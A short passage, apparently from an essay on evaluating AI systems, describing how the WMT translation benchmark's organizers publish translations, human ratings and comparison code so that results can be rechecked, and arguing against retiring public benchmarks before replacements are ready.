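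WMT spreads this power more widely. Its organizers come from universities and several companies, including Google and Cohere, and some of those companies have systems in the comparison. The 2025 organizers published the translations, the human ratings and the code for comparing the metrics with those ratings, so a developer who disputes a result can recalculate it. A rule fixed in advance would similarly limit an AI evaluator's discretion, especially if the evaluator also published a verdict on each item.

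Retiring a public benchmark before a tested replacement is ready forces customers to rely more on companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check.
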